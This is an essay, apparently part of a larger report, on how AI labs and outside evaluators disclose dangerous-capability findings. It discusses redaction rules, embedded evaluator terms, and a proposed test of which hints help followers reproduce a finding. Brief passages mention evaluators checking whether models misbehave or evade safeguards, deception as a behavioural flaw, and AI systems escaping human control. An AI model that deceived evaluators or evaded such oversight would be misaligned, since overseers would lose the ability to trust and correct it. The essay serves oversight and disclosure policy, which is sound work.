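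The curse can also work in the opposite direction. If every holder can veto publication, the most fearful one decides. Ten holders who each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting would block a beneficial disclosure 65% of the time. A majority vote avoids both problems as long as the holders' errors are independent, which they may not be if all the holders rely on the same expert or AI model.

Independent finders may not even know about each other. Two labs that have found the same flaw will each decide whether to withhold it as if no one else had found it, and neither can consult the other without revealing its finding. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can tell them that they have found the same flaw, but only if both have already reported it.

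## How should a lab report a dangerous-capability result?

Once everyone who holds a finding agrees to publish something about it, AI labs usually do so in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and summarises its safety tests. Outside groups run some of those tests. According to OpenAI, they examined how well GPT-5 could plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, among other things. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". If a card doesn't mention a test, readers can't tell whether the result was too hazardous to publish, unimportant or unwelcome.

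Anthropic printed far more detail about Mythos Preview, but a sceptic still could not check the unpatched flaws.

A lab can also tell readers whether the missing parts matter. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. That statement helps readers judge how far to trust the rest without helping anyone reproduce a dangerous finding.

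Evaluators have no agreed rule for how much of their methods to publish. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a tension between being open about methods and limiting the replication of concerning capabilities, but does not say what evaluators should share.

### What the law lets labs leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and how involved outside evaluators were. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

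The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reports. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks. They publish a summary only if and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce those risks. The summary may leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

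Neither text requires a lab to show that a redaction would slow down anyone trying to reproduce the finding. A lab can therefore comply with both even if it removes a harmless paragraph on safety grounds or leaves in a phrase that lets readers skip most of the search.

### The terms for outside evaluators

Someone who has read the passages a lab withheld can say whether they matter. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could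 help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

A lab's redaction rights can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the October terms describe. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

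Anthropic's August risk report offers a rare chance to compare public and private wording on the same subject. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It also said there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, though. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing the uncertainty would have taught a rival almost nothing about how to speed up research, so it is hard to defend leaving it out as a precaution.

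The private version also let METR give a second opinion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards catch them when they don't, so their work offers little guidance on how to report a cyber or biological finding. The publication terms would still apply fairly directly to such a finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the assessor's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency", and Transluce's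 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar right.

| Evaluator and lab | What the lab can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Material in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
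| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and every result about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter most for dangerous capabilities, because these often appear first in unreleased models. Under Transluce's terms, the evaluator could not tell the public about such a result. The unredacted report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would see the result.

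Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, according to terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He is glad the programme exists but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds to such critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

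Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows it. Transluce normally reports security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems to the developer first and to the public within 60 days. It decides case by case about behavioural flaws such as flattery or deception, which may have no specific fix.

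The policy makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone produce a biological weapon. It mentions open-weight models as a special concern because nobody can patch the copies people downloaded. Transluce may also hold back some of its test prompts so it can later check whether a developer fixed the general problem or only the published examples. But a binding agreement with a lab can override the whole policy.

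### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below combines existing disclosure practice with the controlled tests of hints described earlier. No lab appears to have published the results of such a test on one of its own announcements.

1. Name the decision that each reader has to make.
2. List every hint in the draft.
3. Give the task to weaker models and outside experts, with and without the draft, and compare how often they succeed.
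4. Remove or delay the hints that help them most.
5. Have an independent evaluator check the full evidence.
6. Set a release date for the rest, and conditions for releasing it sooner.
7. Repeat the test as public models improve.

In a harmless invented example, an online club uses Millpond, a free draughts program, as the opponent in a prize tournament. A lab's unreleased model finds a trick that beats Millpond every time.

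Millpond's author needs everything, because she has to decide what to repair. The club's organisers need only Millpond's name to decide whether to use a different program tonight. Other labs must decide whether to test their own models on similar programs. Members of the public may want to know that AI has become good at this sort of thing, even though they have no decision to make about draughts. In a real case, a regulator might also have to decide whether to delay the model's release, and would need to know how reliable the result is and what it cost.

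Then comes the list of hints. Each one spares a follower some work, but usually only a few readers need it.

| Hint | What it spares a follower | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Doubt about whether a search can succeed | Everyone |
| Field | Searching other kinds of program | Regulators and the public |
| Target | Choosing among products | People who run the product |
| Location | Examining the rest of the product | The maintainer |
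| Method | Trying approaches that don't work | The maintainer and the evaluator |
| Model | Guessing how capable a system the search requires | Regulators and other labs |
| Cost | Guessing when to give up | Regulators |
| Failed attempts | Repeating them | The evaluator; other readers need only the number |

Cost and failed attempts are hard to leave out, because a capability claim means little without them. A lab can often give a rounded cost and the number of failures without describing what failed. The list should also include facts outside the text, such as the authors' names and the publication date. For example, Google's announcement named a team whose earlier papers contained the main idea behind the secret circuits.

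### How to test a draft

The followers in the test should resemble the people the lab is worried about. Open-weight models are a good choice because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. The lab can also run them on its own computers, without sending the draft to another company. It tests each version of the draft with the same models, scaffold and budget.

In the Millpond test, followers in the comparison group should get 40 popular board-game programs and a general request to look for weaknesses. Giving them one program and asking for the flaw would already be a large hint. The lab should record how often they find Millpond's trick and how often they find something equally useful to a cheat, because a cheat may not care which trick he uses. It should also record false alarms, since somebody has to check them.

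A tester needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% success rate and a 30% one. The table has seven hints besides existence, which makes 128 possible combinations. A cheaper plan starts with the full draft and removes one hint at a time, then starts with bare existence and adds one at a time. Including a control with no draft, this takes at most 17 versions and 1,020 runs, or about $31,000 at $30 a run. That cost is reasonable for a major announcement but not for each of several thousand software flaws, so a lab would have to test one example of each common kind.

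Testers need to do both halves because hints overlap. A draft may name the method in one sentence and imply it in another, so a reader can still learn the method if only one of those sentences is deleted.

A low success rate per run can mislead, because a follower can make many runs. If the draft raises the rate from 1% to 5% and runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 runs rises from about 40% to 92%. The lab should therefore report the chance of at least one success in as many runs as a serious follower could afford.

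Human experts can notice connections that a weak model misses. But an expert who has read the full draft can't then try the task as if they hadn't, so each version needs different experts. If ten experts try one version and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If a lab has only a few experts, it is better to ask them which phrase they would have followed up, and why.

For a biological hazard, a realistic test would create the danger it was meant to measure, so the lab would have to use a harmless task of similar difficulty, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial with beginners. The result might not carry over exactly to the real hazard.

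### Four versions of one sentence

Here are four ways to announce the Millpond result. All the success rates are invented. A weaker public model gets $20 of computing per attempt, and the last column divides $20 by the success rate.

| What the follower reads | Success per attempt (invented) | Average cost of one success |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model found that Millpond miscounts its kings after a double sacrifice in the endgame, so the opponent always wins." | 95% | $21 |
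| "Our model found an endgame trick that always beats Millpond." | 46% | $43 |
| "Our model found a way to beat Millpond every time." | 18% | $111 |
| "Our model found a way to beat a popular board-game program every time." | 3% | $667 |
| No announcement | 2% | $1,000 |

The word "endgame" more than halves the work a follower must do to reproduce the finding. Only Millpond's author needs that detail, and she gets the complete account, so the lab should withhold the word from everyone else until she has repaired the program. Naming Millpond reduces the work sixfold, but the organisers can't act without the name. The lab can tell them privately and give everyone else the sentence about a popular board-game program.

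That sentence appears to be nearly harmless, but the test can't rule out a small effect, only a large one. With 200 attempts for each version, success rates of 3% and 2% mean only six successes and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The public sentence is also not very convincing on its own. The lab could add that an outside evaluator used the trick in 100 games and won them all. A trick that worked only 97% of the time would have about a 5% chance of winning 100 straight games, so the claim of "every time" is at least close to true. The lab could also publish how many programs its model had searched and how many it had beaten. Neither addition names Millpond, but the lab should test the new draft again in case a number is a bigger hint than expected.

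If the tournament had thousands of organisers, the private message would probably leak within hours, and the lab might do better to name Millpond publicly at once. The PHP shutdowns are a precedent, since website owners acted on little more than a name. The test can estimate how much a hint helps a follower, but somebody still has to weigh that against what readers would lose if the hint were left out.

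### Checking the evidence and setting a date

The evaluator should see the finding itself, every version of the draft and the test results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can build confidence in a safety claim and add independence and expertise. To provide this, the evaluator must be able to rerun at least part of the test. Otherwise, a lab could choose weak followers to justify publishing, or very strong ones to justify not publishing. The evaluator should tell readers whether the omitted material would change their view of the result. If the hazardous part is a data set, the lab can instead give it to a third party that controls tiered access.

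On the day of the announcement, a lab should fix the text of the full account, with a cryptographic commitment or a zero-knowledge proof if outsiders need one, and name a date for releasing it. For a software flaw, Transluce's 60 days is a sensible starting point. If a repair will take years, as with encryption, the lab can only promise a date for reviewing whether to release the text.

The lab should publish before the planned date if most users have installed the fix, the details leak, attackers start using the flaw, or another finder reports it. OpenAI's five-stage plan for critical software flaws has similar conditions. The repeated test adds another condition. Suppose that six months later a public model finds the Millpond trick 60% of the time without any announcement and 97% of the time with the full account. Each success then costs an average of $33 without the announcement and $21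 with the full account, so secrecy protects hardly anyone and the lab should publish.

If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a search would roughly halve every three months. A quarterly test therefore seems about right, with an extra test when a much stronger open-weight model appears.

### How the procedure could fail

A determined follower may be more skilled than anyone in the test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says a better scaffold could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Semgrep and Vidoc got opposite results with the same Claude model on the OpenBSD flaw, which supports her point. Testers can allow for this by using several scaffolds and a larger budget. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, a test with ten times the budget shows roughly what an ordinary follower could afford 11 months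 later.

However, more money doesn't help a model that can't recognise the answer. The lab should also give its own strongest model the follower's role, to preview what public models may be able to do later. The test can't measure how well a foreign intelligence agency would do, so every success rate from it is a lower limit.

Redactions can attract attention, as the sentence missing from the Smyth Report did. A black bar in a paragraph about one encryption scheme shows people where to look. The lab can avoid this by writing the public version from scratch and never releasing a fuller draft first. It can also use the same headings in every system card, whether or not there is anything to report under them, so that a gap doesn't stand out.

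This remedy conflicts with honesty about what is missing, which SB 53 also requires. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. Stating the number of redactions and their broad category is often enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that an earlier Anthropic report had five passages that were left out of the public version. That count gives readers some idea of how much they were missing but is of very little help to followers.

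Testing can leak dangerous findings, because each expert and evaluator involved is another person who might talk. Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

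To reduce this risk, a lab can run the models on isolated computers and show each expert only one version of the draft. It can also test the wording on an old flaw of the same kind that everyone has already fixed. If "endgame" was the decisive hint for finding last year's flaw in another program, it is probably a bad word to publish this year. But models may remember the old flaw from their training data, which would make every version of the draft look more dangerous than it is.

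The most serious objection is that a lab could use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing a person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings, that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November, that the information would accelerate other developers, is ambiguous in the same way. Such information is a competitive asset, and it is also a hazard if faster AI development is dangerous.

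The hint test is a partial remedy. A lab that removes a passage for safety reasons should have to show its evaluator that the passage makes others more likely to reproduce the finding. If the passage doesn't, the lab can still withhold it as a trade secret, but should label the redaction that way so readers can tell it from a safety redaction. Someone outside the lab should also judge trade-secret claims. Transluce can take a dispute about redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of the company's management but is still part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

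In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that even an honest evaluator's approval is an opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so she thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims and wants the evidence itself to be public. Her argument is strongest for broad verdicts such as "the risk is low". It applies less to a claim like the one about Millpond, where a program can check the trick. A lab can also partly address her concern by publishing the design and results of the hint test once the finding is safe to release.

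None of this helps if the lab never shows a result to its evaluator. Outsiders are more likely to learn of such a result if they can talk freely to employees and read their messages. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing." She said only two of the four groups at OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and none can read the company's internal chat.
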